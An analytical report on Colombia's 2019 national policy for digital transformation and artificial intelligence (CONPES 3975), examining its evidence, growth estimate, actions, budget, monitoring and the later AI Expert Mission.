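# Colombia's 2019 national policy for digital transformation and artificial intelligence (CONPES 3975)

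## What a CONPES document is and what problem this one set out to fix

CONPES 3975 is a Colombian government policy paper on digital transformation and artificial intelligence (AI). The country's National Council for Economic and Social Policy, known by its Spanish initials as CONPES, approved it on 8 November 2019. It was the first national policy to name AI as a priority, and it gave ministries and agencies tasks with deadlines up to December 2022. *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (CONPES, 2019) has four objectives. One concerns AI, and the other three concern the adoption of digital technology by firms and public bodies, innovation with that technology, and workforce skills. The drafters call the wider change the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a term they took from Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, for the merging of digital,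 physical and biological technologies.

### The council and the force of its documents

CONPES is a council of the president and the ministers. The opening pages of the 2019 policy list President Iván Duque, the vice-president, 17 ministers and the head of the National Planning Department (DNP), the agency that drafts the council's documents and tracks their execution. The Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies (MinTIC) and the Administrative Department of the Presidency, the president's executive office, shared the drafting. A draft has no standing of its own. When the government circulated a later AI policy for comment, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), it stated in a footnote on the cover that the content was not final until the council had approved it.

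An approved CONPES document directs government agencies, but it is not a statute, since Congress has no part in it. In the closing recommendations of the 2019 policy, DNP and MinTIC ask the council to approve the policy and to "request" specific actions from specific agencies. For example, MinTIC is to design an ethical framework for AI, and the Presidency is to coordinate regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under adapted rules. The recommendations name no penalty for an agency that fails to deliver. The plan's targets are subject to available funding, though agencies must still report on them. Compliance therefore depends on the authority of the president and ministers and on the periodic reports that DNP collects. Such a document places no obligations on private firms, so where the policy sought to change the rules for business, it had to assign someone to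 propose new legal texts.

The 2018-2022 National Development Plan has a different legal status from a CONPES document because Congress passed it as Law 1955 of 2019. Each Colombian government sets out its programme in a National Development Plan. Duque's plan consisted of "pacts" and, according to CONPES, was the first to give digital transformation a leading role in the country's development. Its seventh pact set out two routes: broadband and digital inclusion for the whole population, and the use of advanced technologies such as AI, blockchain and connected devices in government and markets. CONPES 3975 mainly covers the second route and leaves connectivity to other policies, although it calls connectivity a necessary condition for everything else.

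The 2019 policy also built on CONPES 3920, the national big data policy that the council approved in 2018. That policy aimed to have data managed as an asset that produces social and economic value. AI systems need large amounts of data, as Bravo, Lozano and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Impacto económico y social de la implementación de la estrategia*, a consultancy study for a Colombian big data strategy. The 2019 policy therefore carried forward the data infrastructure that CONPES 3920 was meant to produce.

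### Why earlier policies fell short

By 2019 the Colombian state had two decades of digital policies behind it, and the drafters found three faults in them.

Most of the effort had gone into government services. A "connectivity agenda" of 2000 (CONPES 3072) led to a series of decrees between 2008 and 2018 under which agencies put procedures online, opened a single online point of access for citizens and built a government intranet. CONPES 3975 judged the overall results positive but noted that only the most recent policies included other sectors and the public.

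Digital skills had lagged behind equipment. A programme that began in 1999 supplied computers to state schools, but a 2017 evaluation by the Universidad Nacional found that its benefits were concentrated among teachers and in towns. Between 2010 and 2018, the Vive Digital plans set up 5,650 internet kiosks and 893 larger access points, but their running costs then became a problem.

Technology had a minor place in Colombia's productivity policy. The 2008 competitiveness policy (CONPES 3527) listed information and communications technology (ICT) among its main lines of action, but CONPES 3975 found that in 2019 ICT was still not among the strategic components of the national competitiveness system. The 2016 productive development policy (CONPES 3866) did not give ICT a central role either.

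This history mostly criticises what earlier policies left out. CONPES 3975 cites impact evaluations for the school computers and the first Vive Digital plan, and acknowledges that the 2008 competitiveness policy "did not fully materialise". For the other policies, it describes what each decree or document contained and seldom examines how much of it agencies carried out. A policy can fail because it has the wrong aims or because nobody carries it out, and these problems need different remedies. CONPES 3975 leans towards the first explanation, and so towards a broader policy.

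### The diagnosis and its evidence

The diagnosis opens with two international rankings. In the United Nations e-government index, Colombia fell from 31st in the world in 2010 to 61st in 2018, and from 3rd to 9th in the Americas. In the digital competitiveness ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, it fell from 49th in 2014 to 58th of 63 countries in 2019. CONPES attributed this lag to four causes: barriers to adopting digital technology, too little innovation with it, a shortage of suitable skills, and a lack of preparation for AI.

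The rankings support the claim that Colombia was losing ground relative to other countries. They cannot show that it was getting worse, because a country that improves every year still drops if others improve faster. The comparison also uses only two years, and the first may have been unusually good. The rankings do not identify a cause either. The UN index averages online services, telecommunications networks and education levels, so a fall may have little to do with the quality of government websites. CONPES 3975 reports elsewhere that Colombia's online services scored above those of Portugal and Switzerland in the Global Innovation Index for 2018.

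For barriers in the private sector, the main evidence is a 2017 survey by ANDI, the national business association, which asked companies what stood in the way of a successful digital transformation. The answers were:

| Barrier | Share of companies citing it |
|---|---|
| Lack of culture | 74.1% |
| Lack of knowledge | 61.6% |
| Budget | 56.3% |
| Lack of the right mentality | 50.9% |
| No clear business model | 46.4% |
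| Lack of leadership | 42.9% |
| Lack of human capital | 26.8% |

CONPES 3975 defines "lack of culture" as the absence of means within a company for exploring new technologies, so that the company only digitises its existing processes and leaves its business model alone. This comes close to describing a firm that has not transformed itself, which is the outcome it is supposed to explain. The survey also records only what managers believe. Finding out whether culture matters would require comparing otherwise similar firms that did and did not adopt the technology, or following the same firms over time.

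MinTIC's own survey from the same year, of 3,011 firms in industry, commerce and services, suggests otherwise. It found that 66% of the firms had no department or person in charge of ICT. The most common reason, given by 69.7%, was that the business did not need it, while 16.8% saw no use in it and 15.6% mentioned the cost. AI was the least used of the eight tools in the survey, and 88.3% of firms did not use it. AI use was also low among large Colombian firms, at 9.7%, according to MinTIC figures for 2017 in a presentation published by Asimet (2019), a Chilean industry association.

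If most firms without ICT staff see no need for them, they may be unaware of the benefits, or they may have correctly judged that the investment would not pay. CONPES 3975 recognises this and suggests that weak competition gave firms little reason to innovate, citing Colombia's rank of 110th out of 141 countries for domestic competition in the World Economic Forum's 2019 competitiveness report. This is plausible, but the document does not test it. Guatemala (59th) and Honduras (93rd) rank well above Colombia on that measure, and the document offers no evidence that firms there use more technology.

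From a MinTIC study of 5,067 micro, small and medium-sized firms, CONPES 3975 concludes that most such businesses were "incredulous" about technology, meaning that they saw a use for it only in a few specific activities. That conclusion goes further than the figures, which show a majority only among micro firms (54%), compared with 32% of small firms and 36% of medium-sized ones.

The evidence on public bodies is weaker still. DNP compared national agencies' average scores in a government reporting system with the best scores. In four relevant areas, including digital government and digital security, the averages ranged from 72.5 to 77.4, which was 13.9 to 24.6 points below the top scorer. CONPES 3975 calls this performance inadequate. But the average is below the maximum in any group whose scores differ, and the comparison does not establish what score would be adequate.

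On innovation, the second cause, CONPES 3975 relies on a 2018 World Economic Forum report in which Colombia scored 3.6 out of 7 for company investment in emerging technologies, compared with 4.6 for Canada and 6 for the United States. The seven comparison countries are all rich, so the gap shows how far Colombia was behind the leaders but cannot show whether it was doing badly for its income. The two business surveys also produced very different figures. ANDI found use of disruptive technologies as high as 42% in industry, while no advanced technology exceeded 8% in MinTIC's survey. Different samples and definitions probably explain much of the difference.

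Of the problems CONPES 3975 identifies, the skills gap has the weakest evidence. The main evidence is a Gartner survey of 3,160 chief information officers in 98 countries, 47% of whom expected to need new skills for AI, but this measures global demand. For Colombia, the drafters cited a 2016 labour ministry study, which identified 172 types of ICT job that technology might change, only 11 of them new. They also cited the country's fall from 52nd to 57th place in the knowledge component of the IMD ranking between 2015 and 2019. They gave no count of unfilled posts or of graduates, and companies in the ANDI survey ranked lack of human capital last among seven barriers. These figures do not demonstrate a shortage, though there may still have been one, since firms that have not begun to use a technology would hardly notice that they lack people to run it.

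In 2019, the drafters had to rely on opinion surveys and country scores because firm-level data on AI came only later. *La difusión de la inteligencia artificial en una economía emergente*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), merged three national surveys to give what it presents as the first comprehensive account of AI adoption among Colombian manufacturers.

### Preparation for AI and the 4.5% estimate

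The fourth cause was that Colombia was not ready for the economic and social changes that AI would bring. As part of this argument, CONPES cited the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Colombia had signed up to in May 2019. The principles call for inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and security, and accountability. CONPES reported that six months later the country had not implemented them and had no specific regulation or measurement under way. This fairly described the work to be done, but it is hard to credit as a cause of slow innovation because the principles were so new.

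CONPES 3975 adds 14 principles of its own, which show what readiness means in the policy. The first two concern creating a Colombian market for AI, the third requires evidence before the state regulates it, and the seventh concerns an ethical framework.

CONPES 3975 also cites an index of readiness for automation by The Economist and the engineering company ABB. Colombia ranked 19th of 25 countries with 46 points out of 100, scoring 54 for education policy and 41 each for its innovation environment and labour market policy. The document treats this as a shortfall against the world average, but 25 countries are not enough to establish one. The index is more directly relevant to AI than anything else in the diagnosis, but it grades policies and conditions, so a low score predicts difficulty without showing that it has already occurred.

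CONPES 3975 states that AI could mean "minimum annual growth of 4.5%" of gross domestic product (GDP) over the next ten years. It credits the estimate to "CIPPEC, 2018", but its bibliography has no matching entry. The Standard CIO (2018), a technology trade outlet, reported that Microsoft had commissioned CIPPEC, an Argentine think tank, to study the effect of AI on seven Latin American economies over ten years, with a chapter on Colombia.

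The Argentine chapter shows how the estimates work. In *Inteligencia artificial y crecimiento económico*, Albrieu, Rapetti and colleagues (2018) used a standard growth model, in which output depends on labour, capital and the productivity with which an economy combines them. In their model, AI raises output by automating tasks, so that the same workforce produces more, and by leading to new products and ideas, which raise productivity. They ran three scenarios for Argentina, where trend growth had been 3.0% a year since 1990. Without AI adoption, the economy grows by 2.0% a year. If AI spreads as fast as earlier information technology did, growth is 3.7%. The highest figure, 4.4%, requires an automation effect 1.5 times as strong as that of the earlier technology, plus half the productivity growth that emerging Asia achieved during its boom. They warned that the results were illustrative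 and not predictions.

All three percentages are growth rates for the whole economy. AI's contribution is the difference between scenarios, so it depends on the baseline. It is 2.4 percentage points a year compared with no adoption, and 0.7 compared with adoption at the old pace. For Colombia, IDB's *Artificial intelligence to boost Latin American and Caribbean economies*, an undated summary of a separate report, gives the same 4.5% as the policy. In the summary, this is clearly total growth, compared with 3.7% without the boost from AI. By these figures, AI adds 0.8 points.

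So the 4.5% is very probably total growth in a favourable scenario, but the drafters presented it as the least that AI would add. This inference rests on the sister chapter and the IDB's matching figure, and there is no evidence that the IDB and CIPPEC figures have a common origin. Still, the two readings imply very different gains from AI. An economy growing at 4.5% a year for ten years ends up 55% bigger, but only 8% bigger than it would have been at 3.7%.

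Other estimates also make 4.5 points from AI alone look implausible. In the same month as the council's approval, Bravo and colleagues cited a McKinsey projection that AI would add about 1.2% a year to world GDP, comparable to the effect of the steam engine. They cautioned that such gains come late, since technologies have typically taken 8 to 28 years to go from commercial availability to near-universal use. In January 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Latin America lags in unlocking AI value* estimated that AI could raise the region's productivity by 1.9 to 2.3% a year, but reported that the economic value captured was still limited.

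## The tasks, deadlines, responsible agencies and money

Each of the four causes in the diagnosis became an objective of the policy. CONPES divided the objectives into 14 action lines and the lines into actions.

| Objective | Action lines | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the barriers to digital technology in firms and public bodies | 1. Culture and knowledge in firms; 2. Legal and institutional changes for business; 3. Digital government | 14 |
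| Create conditions for digital innovation | 4. International alliances; 5. Entrepreneurship; 6. Innovation in the public sector; 7. High-impact projects | 19 |
| Strengthen workforce skills | 8. Digital skills throughout schooling; 9. Schools and emerging technologies; 10. Innovation in education; 11. International alliances for training; 12. Education for AI | 9 |
| Prepare Colombia for AI | 13. Conditions for developing AI; 14. Other digital technologies | 21 |

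The main text lists 63 tasks if each is counted once. *Ethical Frameworks and Regulatory Governance* (Thoene, García Alonso and Dávila Benavides, 2024) lists 62. The official list is in the Action and Monitoring Plan, a spreadsheet annexed to the policy, which may split or merge some tasks. Some tasks also overlap. For example, opening C Emprende, a campus for start-ups, appears under both entrepreneurship and AI, with the same dates.

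### How the actions assign work

Most actions specify an agency, an output, a purpose, a start month and an end month. The Ministry of Labour, for example, had from November 2019 to December 2020 to produce a national study of how AI would affect the labour market. Anyone can check whether such a study exists. The Presidency's task of "accompanying and coordinating" the creation of regulatory sandboxes between January 2020 and December 2021 is harder to judge, because one meeting and a dozen working sandboxes could both count as coordination. MinTIC had until June 2021 to propose legal texts on new business models, AI and blockchain for the private sector to comment on, and it could complete that action even if none of the texts became law.

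Seventeen agencies lead at least one of the 63 actions, counting only the first agency named for each action. MinTIC leads 16. DNP and the ministries of commerce and education lead seven each, the Presidency leads six, and Colciencias, the state science agency, leads four. The other 11 agencies lead the remaining 16. Only ten of the 63 actions appear as specific requests in the closing recommendations, and three of those ten belong to the AI objective.

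### The digital lines

Two actions concerned the trading of electronic invoices, which would let a business sell an unpaid bill for immediate cash. The tax and customs agency, DIAN, had until June 2020 to open a platform where firms could trade them. The Ministry of Commerce had until December 2020, six months later, to write the rules for this trade, although those rules were supposed to guide the platform's technical design.

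MinTIC was to help move government procedures to a single state portal by December 2020. The Ministry of Health had until December 2022 to provide the basic services for sharing medical records, but hospitals and clinics remained responsible for their own equipment, so the ministry could finish its part before any hospital had exchanged a record. The Ministry of Labour was to propose a reform of the 2008 teleworking law by December 2020, and the Ministry of Education had until September 2022 to design curriculum guidelines on skills for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, with an emphasis on AI.

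### The 20 actions for AI

Action line 13 contains almost all of the AI objective. Line 14 has one action, a DNP method for forecasting which digital technologies will matter.

| Subject | Action in line 13 | Lead agency | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and inclusion | Ethical framework for AI | MinTIC | Jan–Nov 2020 |
| | Standards for inclusive AI systems | MinTIC | Feb 2020–Dec 2021 |
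| Security | Cybersecurity policy that covers AI | DNP | Nov 2019–Mar 2020 |
| Regulation and trials | Plan to help supervisory agencies set up AI sandboxes | Presidency | Jan 2020–Dec 2022 |
| | Report on regulation that affects the AI market | DNP | Feb–Dec 2020 |
| Data | Data infrastructure under CONPES 3920 | MinTIC | Feb–Dec 2020 |
| | Guidelines for data trusts and data commons | MinTIC | Feb–Dec 2020 |
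| Research and use | Permanent funding line for AI research | Colciencias | Nov 2019–Jun 2020 |
| | Plan to transfer AI knowledge to firms | Colciencias | Nov 2019–Mar 2021 |
| | Trial uses of AI in public services | MinTIC | Jun 2020–Dec 2022 |
| | Site for the C Emprende campus | Ministry of Commerce | Nov 2019–Mar 2020 |
| Talent and jobs | Scheme to bring in AI experts | Colciencias | Nov 2019–Aug 2020 |
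| | Study of AI and the labour market | Ministry of Labour | Nov 2019–Dec 2020 |
| | Plan for training executives and technicians | MinTIC | Jan–Dec 2020 |
| | Teacher training | Ministry of Education | Nov 2019–Sep 2022 |
| | Vocational programme in programming and data | SENA, the national training service | Nov 2019–Jun 2021 |
| | Guidelines for reforming the school computer programme | DNP | Nov 2019–Dec 2020 |
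| International advice | Work plan for the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Presidency | Jan 2020–May 2021 |
| | International council of experts | Presidency | Jan–Oct 2020 |
| | Plan to track OECD recommendations | DNP | Feb–Dec 2020 |

Thirteen of the 20 actions were due by the end of 2020, within 14 months of approval. Eleven of them were to produce a document, such as a plan, a study or a set of guidelines. The Presidency leads only three actions but supports eight others.

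The ethical framework has the most detailed specification. CONPES required it to cover at least justice, transparency, freedom, responsibility, inclusion and human rights. It also had to address the ethics of data, algorithms and developers' conduct separately, and give "specific and concrete mechanisms" for applying each principle. The inclusion standards were to identify which groups in Colombia AI might marginalize and how to involve them in design. MinTIC was to publish these standards among its digital government guides, which are aimed at public bodies.

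The cybersecurity policy was due less than five months after CONPES 3975 was approved. It was to protect users of AI systems against threats such as adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker feeds a system manipulated data to make it err. The Presidency was to help supervisory agencies design two kinds of regulatory trial, sandboxes and "regulatory beaches". A beach works like a sandbox but admits more firms and sectors, lasts longer than a year and tackles industry-wide problems, according to *The Colombian Case* (Muñoz, Tamayo Uribe and Guio Español, 2021).

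MinTIC was to carry out the data infrastructure measures that resulted from the 2018 big data policy. It was also to write guidelines for data trusts and data commons, which are arrangements for managing data on behalf of many users, and set out the regulation they would need.

The labour market study was supposed to help decide which skills to teach, but SENA's vocational programme and the teacher training began in the same month as the study, which was not due for more than another year. The designers of both could at best have used its findings for later revisions.

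### The principles and the dispute over the market

CONPES adopted 14 principles to guide this work:

1. Create a market for AI, with Colombia as its "laboratory".
2. Give priority to innovations that create new markets.
3. Support any regulation of AI with evidence that the state needs to intervene.
4. Experiment with regulation, and govern AI according to risk.
5. Build data infrastructure that developers can easily use.
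6. Use the AI market to promote equity and inclusion.
7. Address ethics and security through an ethical framework.
8. Make credible commitments that rest on consensus.
9. Experiment with ways of developing talent.
10. Give universities and research a strategic role in creating the market.
11. Attract talent from abroad.
12. Base policies on the future of work on evidence.
13. Make the state both a facilitator and a major user of AI.
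14. Keep learning from the international community.

Seven of the 14 principles refer to creating or developing an AI market, and the sixth, on inclusion, proposes to reach poor people by directing AI at "non-traditional consumers". This wording is better evidence of the policy's priorities than the order of the principles. The order does not prove a ranking, since CONPES did not describe it as one, and action line 13 puts the ethical framework first and the inclusion standards second.

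Muñoz and colleagues give the fullest defence of this approach. One of them, Guio Español, directed the technical assistance for the strategy from CAF, a Latin American development bank, according to Thoene and colleagues. They argue that AI is hard to regulate because autonomous systems make it difficult to establish who caused a harm, outsiders cannot see how the systems work, development teams are spread across countries, and the technology keeps changing. They add that a developing country has further reasons for caution. If it copies the European Union's data protection law, the costs fall on small local firms, and if it writes its own rules, large foreign companies may leave because they earn little there.

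Muñoz and colleagues favour "smart regulation" over self-regulation by companies. Firms have weak incentives to limit a profitable product, they know more than the government does, and most design their safeguards for their home country's population. Under smart regulation, government and business share the work, and regulators learn from supervised trials, or sandboxes, before they write general rules. On this view, the evidence requirement in the third principle protects a young market from badly informed rules, and sandboxes supply the evidence.

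Thoene and colleagues classify states by how actively they control the risks of AI and how actively they promote its development. From policy documents and a single interview, with Guio Español himself, they conclude that Colombia follows a "market-oriented state model that promotes self-regulation". The ethical framework fits this description because it is guidance, not law. Other parts of the plan fit less well, since they have the government fund AI research, back venture capital funds and become a major user of the technology rather than leave innovation entirely to private firms.

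infojustice's *The deficiencies of Artificial Intelligence policies* (2023) objects that the Duque government produced documents to promote AI without evaluating the impacts. The report on regulation has a similar imbalance. DNP was to find out whether existing rules harmed the development of the AI market and to suggest changes. It had no matching instruction to look for gaps that left people unprotected.

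A more basic criticism concerns the assumption that AI brings development. In her undergraduate thesis, *¿Hacia una visión decolonial de la tecnología?*, Rivera Aldana (2022) examines the language of six Colombian policy documents and argues that optimistic accounts of AI play down its harms to vulnerable groups in poorer countries, which mainly supply data and consume technology developed elsewhere. CONPES acknowledged that AI could deepen inequality. Its main responses were the inclusion standards and a market that reaches more people, but widening the market does little about who owns the technology.

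In the seventh principle, CONPES named the private sector and expert academics as partners in developing the ethical principles. It did not name civil society or the people whom AI systems would affect. Flórez Rojas (2023) warns in *Pensamiento de diseño y marcos éticos para la Inteligencia Artificial* that whichever party dominates the discussion sometimes skews the rules on new technologies.

Much of this dispute is about what to do while evidence is scarce. Under the third principle, the default is to add no rule. But if outsiders cannot see how AI systems work, as Muñoz and colleagues hold, regulators will find it hardest to prove that rules are needed where harm is well hidden. Sandboxes help only with the firms that enter them. The policy also sets no equivalent test for promoting AI, and the growth estimate that CONPES used to show the benefits was very probably a misreading. The case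 for trials before general rules is persuasive, but it would equally support a policy that put ethics first.

### The budget

The policy's estimated cost is 121,619 million pesos, which Convergencia Latina's *Policy for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence contemplates actions until 2022* (2019) converts to US$35 million.

| Agency | Actions led | Million pesos, 2019–2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
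| Ministry of Education | 7 | 55,424 | 45.6% |
| MinTIC | 16 | 40,239 | 33.1% |
| DIAN (tax and customs) | 2 | 15,272 | 12.6% |
| Ministry of Health | 1 | 3,155 | 2.6% |
| DNP | 7 | 2,386 | 2.0% |
| SENA | 2 | 2,070 | 1.7% |
| Presidency | 6 | 1,884 | 1.5% |
| Ministry of Justice | 1 | 759 | 0.6% |
| National archive | 2 | 300 | 0.2% |
| Ministry of Labour | 2 | 80 | 0.1% |
| National development finance company | 1 | 50 | under 0.1% |
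| Ministry of Commerce | 7 | – | – |
| Colciencias | 4 | – | – |
| National spectrum agency | 1 | – | – |
| Bancóldex (development bank) | 1 | – | – |
| Public procurement agency | 2 | no entry | – |
| Financial regulation unit | 1 | no entry | – |

CONPES called these figures indicative. The policy created no fund, and agencies had to find the money by prioritizing within their own budgets. An agency with a dash instead of a cost may still have had to spend money. Bancóldex, for instance, had to include digital innovation among the areas it invested in through venture capital funds, which takes money, but its row shows no cost. Agencies with no cost entered lead 16 of the 63 actions.

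The most important case for AI is Colciencias, which had to open a permanent funding line for AI research by June 2020. The table gives no amount for any year. Colciencias may have planned to use existing research funds, but without a figure, readers can't tell from the table whether the state met its commitment, because even one small call for proposals could count as the funding line. The Ministry of Labour did have a budget, but its 80 million pesos (about US$23,000 at the same exchange rate) had to cover both the national study of AI and jobs and the proposal for a new teleworking law.

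The table gives totals by agency, not by action, so it also does not show how much the AI objective would cost. Nearly half the money is for the Ministry of Education, which leads only one of the 20 actions in line 13. MinTIC leads six of them, but it also leads ten elsewhere in the plan. *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, puts the budget at between 1 and 5 million a year, without naming a currency. If that means dollars, it is well below the Colombian table's average of almost US$9 million a year, and the entry does not explain the difference.

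The spending is concentrated in the first two years. The table assigns 24,398 million pesos to 2019, 58,736 million to 2020, 21,333 million to 2021 and 17,152 million to 2022. MinTIC accounts for more than half of the 2020 amount. A fifth of the total falls in 2019, including 13,052 million pesos for the Ministry of Education, although the council approved the policy with less than eight weeks of that year left. This suggests the estimate includes programmes that were already running, so the US$35 million is probably not all new money.

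CONPES 4144, the 2025 AI policy, significantly increased investment and set a planning horizon of 2030, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Valencia Grajales, Marín Galeano and Ortiz-Clavijo, 2025).

### Deadlines and monitoring

In the executive summary, CONPES stated that Colombia would achieve the policy's aims in five years. The actions and budget cover just over three years, from November 2019 to December 2022. The policy does not explain the discrepancy. The five years may be the calendar years 2019 to 2023, since the closing report was due in 2023. Five full years would end in November 2024, almost two years after the last action ended.

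Agencies had to report their progress at cut-off dates every 30 June and 31 December, from December 2019 to December 2022. The National Planning Department (DNP) was to combine and publish the information, then complete a closing report by 30 June 2023. Three actions were due by the first cut-off, 53 days after the policy was approved: a digital transformation service for firms, a document on 5G mobile networks, and a first work plan for the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

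The reports were to follow the indicators in the Action and Monitoring Plan, which track whether agencies carried out their tasks and spent their budgets. Agencies supplied information about their own work to DNP, which compiled it. DNP had also helped draft the policy and led seven of the actions. The monitoring arrangements include no independent check or evaluation of the policy's effects, and the OECD entry, last updated in September 2022, records that no evaluation had taken place.

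MinTIC and the national statistics agency were to survey households and firms during 2020 to measure digital transformation across the country. This could have provided some evidence of results, but the plan sets no date for a second survey, and a single round cannot show change over time.

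## The presidential office, the AI task force and the Expert Mission

The Presidency led only six of the 63 actions and had 1.5% of the budget, but it was central to the work on AI. fAIr LAC, an IDB initiative on responsible AI, describes it as the entity that "has led the AI agenda in the country". One advisory office within the Presidency was responsible for this work, and its name, rank and powers changed several times.

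### The presidential advisory office

Duque reorganised the office on 4 October 2019, five weeks before the council approved the policy. Under *Decreto 1784 de 2019* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2019), it became the advisory office for economic affairs and digital transformation. It advised the president and cabinet on digital transformation, the Fourth Industrial Revolution, e-commerce and cybersecurity in public bodies. It also coordinated the agencies that worked on digital transformation and monitored their commitments. It could not give orders to a ministry. Its strongest power was to issue guidelines on public spending on technology, in coordination with the agencies responsible. None of its 11 functions mentions AI by name, and four concern general economic and social matters, such as economic briefings and the "Orange Economy", Duque's programme for the creative industries.

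A separate office for management and compliance tracked whether ministries were delivering the president's priorities. Duque merged it with the digital transformation office in 2021, through Decree 1185. The new office for digital transformation, management and compliance kept the digital functions and also had to monitor agencies' joint work, report on it to the president and advise on indicators. In principle, this helped AI policy, because the officials who coordinated digital work now also monitored ministries on the president's behalf. But they had to monitor the whole government programme, of which AI was a small part.

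Víctor Muñoz headed the office before he became director of the whole Presidency, and María Lucía Villalba was in charge of the office by the end of 2021, according to Camacho Gutiérrez (2022), who studied the government's AI consultations for the Colombian digital rights organisation Fundación Karisma. Muñoz's promotion gave AI an advocate who regularly attended meetings of the cabinet and of CONPES. He and two co-authors also wrote the paper that defends "smart regulation", so they were partly defending his own work.

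The decree does not set the size of the office's staff, but the AI team was probably small. Two of its advisers, Pablo Gómez Ayerbe and María Paula Mujica, co-wrote both the Ethical Framework and the Expert Mission's report. Camacho Gutiérrez found that the office had no social media accounts and that Muñoz announced two AI consultations from his personal Twitter account.

Gustavo Petro, who succeeded Duque in August 2022, removed the office on 30 December that year. *Decreto 2647 de 2022* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2022) repealed the decrees that the office was based on. The original list of units, published by the state agency for international cooperation (APC-Colombia, 2023), does not include one for digital transformation, and neither does the list as amended in April 2024. The old office's compliance work had a clear successor in a Compliance Unit that tracks the president's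 priorities. For its digital work, the decree gives only a general rule that the business of abolished units passes to the ministries in charge of each policy. MinTIC and the science ministry are among the recipients it names.

The timing was bad for CONPES 3975 because agencies' last reporting cut-off was the next day, 31 December, and DNP still had to write the closing report. But work could have continued for a while, since existing staff kept their functions until the government approved a new staffing plan.

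Petro's government kept some of this work in the Presidency, but less formally. *Uso responsable de la IA* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia), an undated ethics guide for public bodies, credits Saúl Kattan as senior consultant for digital transformation, along with a group coordinator and three advisers. Kattan also chaired the board of Ecopetrol, the state-controlled oil company, according to *Agenda foro lanzamiento de la hoja de ruta en inteligencia artificial*, the science ministry's programme for the launch of its AI roadmap. Since the 2022 decree lists no digital transformation unit, his influence probably rested more on his access to the president than on legal powers. A later president could drop such a post without changing the Presidency's structure. The official text of the decree still had no digital transformation office in April 2026, so unless Petro added one in his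 last four months, his successor took office that August without one.

### The AI task force

In November 2020 the office and the development bank CAF published a paper by Armando Guio Español on a task force for the development and implementation of AI. The AI action lines in CONPES 3975 had not called for a task force. The Presidency's file name for the paper labels it a proposal and dates it 20 November, less than six weeks before the end of the year. These details cast doubt on a report in LatinNews' *Colombia* that the country appointed the task force in 2020.

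The AI task force most likely remained a proposal, or at least did not last. When the Expert Mission ended in 2022, the government chose an existing committee to follow up the Mission's recommendations on AI, although a working task force would have been the obvious choice. Camacho Gutiérrez lists the paper as officially published, but that does not establish that the task force ever existed.

### The Expert Mission and its projects

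The Expert Mission did meet. The government launched it on 21 October 2021 with ten experts under Sandra Cortesi, a fellow at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center. CAF (2021), which supported the Mission alongside the IDB and the World Bank, described the Mission's role as setting out a roadmap for implementing the government's AI policy. When the Mission began, the policy was almost two years old, and 16 of the 20 actions in line 13 had already passed their deadlines.

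The presidential office ran the secretariat with help from DNP. *Recomendaciones para el desarrollo y fortalecimiento de la IA en Colombia* (Gómez Ayerbe, Mujica and colleagues, 2022) records four plenary meetings in nine months, on 23 November 2021 and on 25 January, 10 March and 25 May 2022. Between meetings the experts worked in subgroups, and Cortesi reviewed progress every week.

Six people drafted this final report: two advisers from the presidential office, three from DNP, and Guio Español, as a member of the IDB's expert network. Muñoz and Villalba supervised the work with Cortesi and officials from DNP and the IDB. The experts contributed ideas and suggestions but did not write the report. It does not bind any of them, so it cannot show how far they agreed with one another. When the report has the Mission "celebrate" MinTIC's training programmes, the government is describing its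 own work.

The Mission left three projects:

- **A learning platform** was to explain AI to people with little technical knowledge, including teachers.
- **A policy laboratory** was to study gender and the future of work. The government signed a memorandum of understanding for it with iNNpulsa, the state agency for entrepreneurship, and the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce.
- **A sustainability roadmap** covered both the environmental uses of AI and its energy consumption. One of the experts wrote it with the World Bank and a team from the Technical University of Munich.

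Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues state that the roadmap, the laboratory and the platform had all been implemented "in a first phase" and had people in charge, but the details they give are more modest. The roadmap existed as a document, the evidence for the laboratory is an agreement to carry it out, and elsewhere they describe the platform as something the Mission was still developing. The drafters were still consulting web pages on 19 July 2022, less than three weeks before Duque's term ended on 7 August, and the report gives no budget for a second phase of any of the three. Their future therefore depended on the next government.

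### The recommendations

The report has nine groups of recommendations. The one that adds most to the 2019 policy is algorithmic impact assessment, in which communities and other interested parties evaluate an AI system and decide whether its use is acceptable. The report argues that a government that uses such systems without a framework of responsibility may lose track of how it reaches decisions, which makes it harder for officials to notice bias and errors and gives the public less power to appeal. CONPES 3975 set no such test for the state's own use of AI. The report also proposes internal and external audits of algorithms in the public and private sectors. It says the government "could" lead these measures, which is weaker than the wording of the 2019 actions.

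On jobs and skills, the Mission favoured "active observation", which means running trials at home before committing to large programmes. The effects of AI on work were still uncertain, so building many technology parks and universities might cost a great deal without a clear return. If Colombia waited for other countries to find the answers, it would lose time in which it could learn, and imported programmes often fail to suit local conditions.

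This advice is sensible and close to the experimental approach in CONPES 3975, but it depends on measuring the results of trials. Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues acknowledged that Colombia had few measurements of technology and that policy evaluation was at an early stage. They asked for better data and a regular report on the state of AI and AI policy.

The report praises a programme that had trained 100,000 programmers but warns against relying on one profession. It argues that Colombian technicians might struggle to compete with those abroad, while the country neglected social scientists and creative workers. Instead, it recommends adding AI to existing degrees, such as medicine and law. The warning is reasonable, but the report offers no data for its claim that Colombia is especially strong in creative work. It also calls for training data in Colombian Spanish and the country's other languages,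 a say for farmers and students in systems meant for them, and continued work on the Ethical Framework by future governments.

These recommendations were to feed into the 2022-2026 National Development Plan. The Digital Transformation and Economy Committee, part of the National Competitiveness and Innovation System, was to follow up on them and coordinate action. The recommendations set no deadlines and named few agencies, so the committee had much less to check than DNP had under CONPES 3975.

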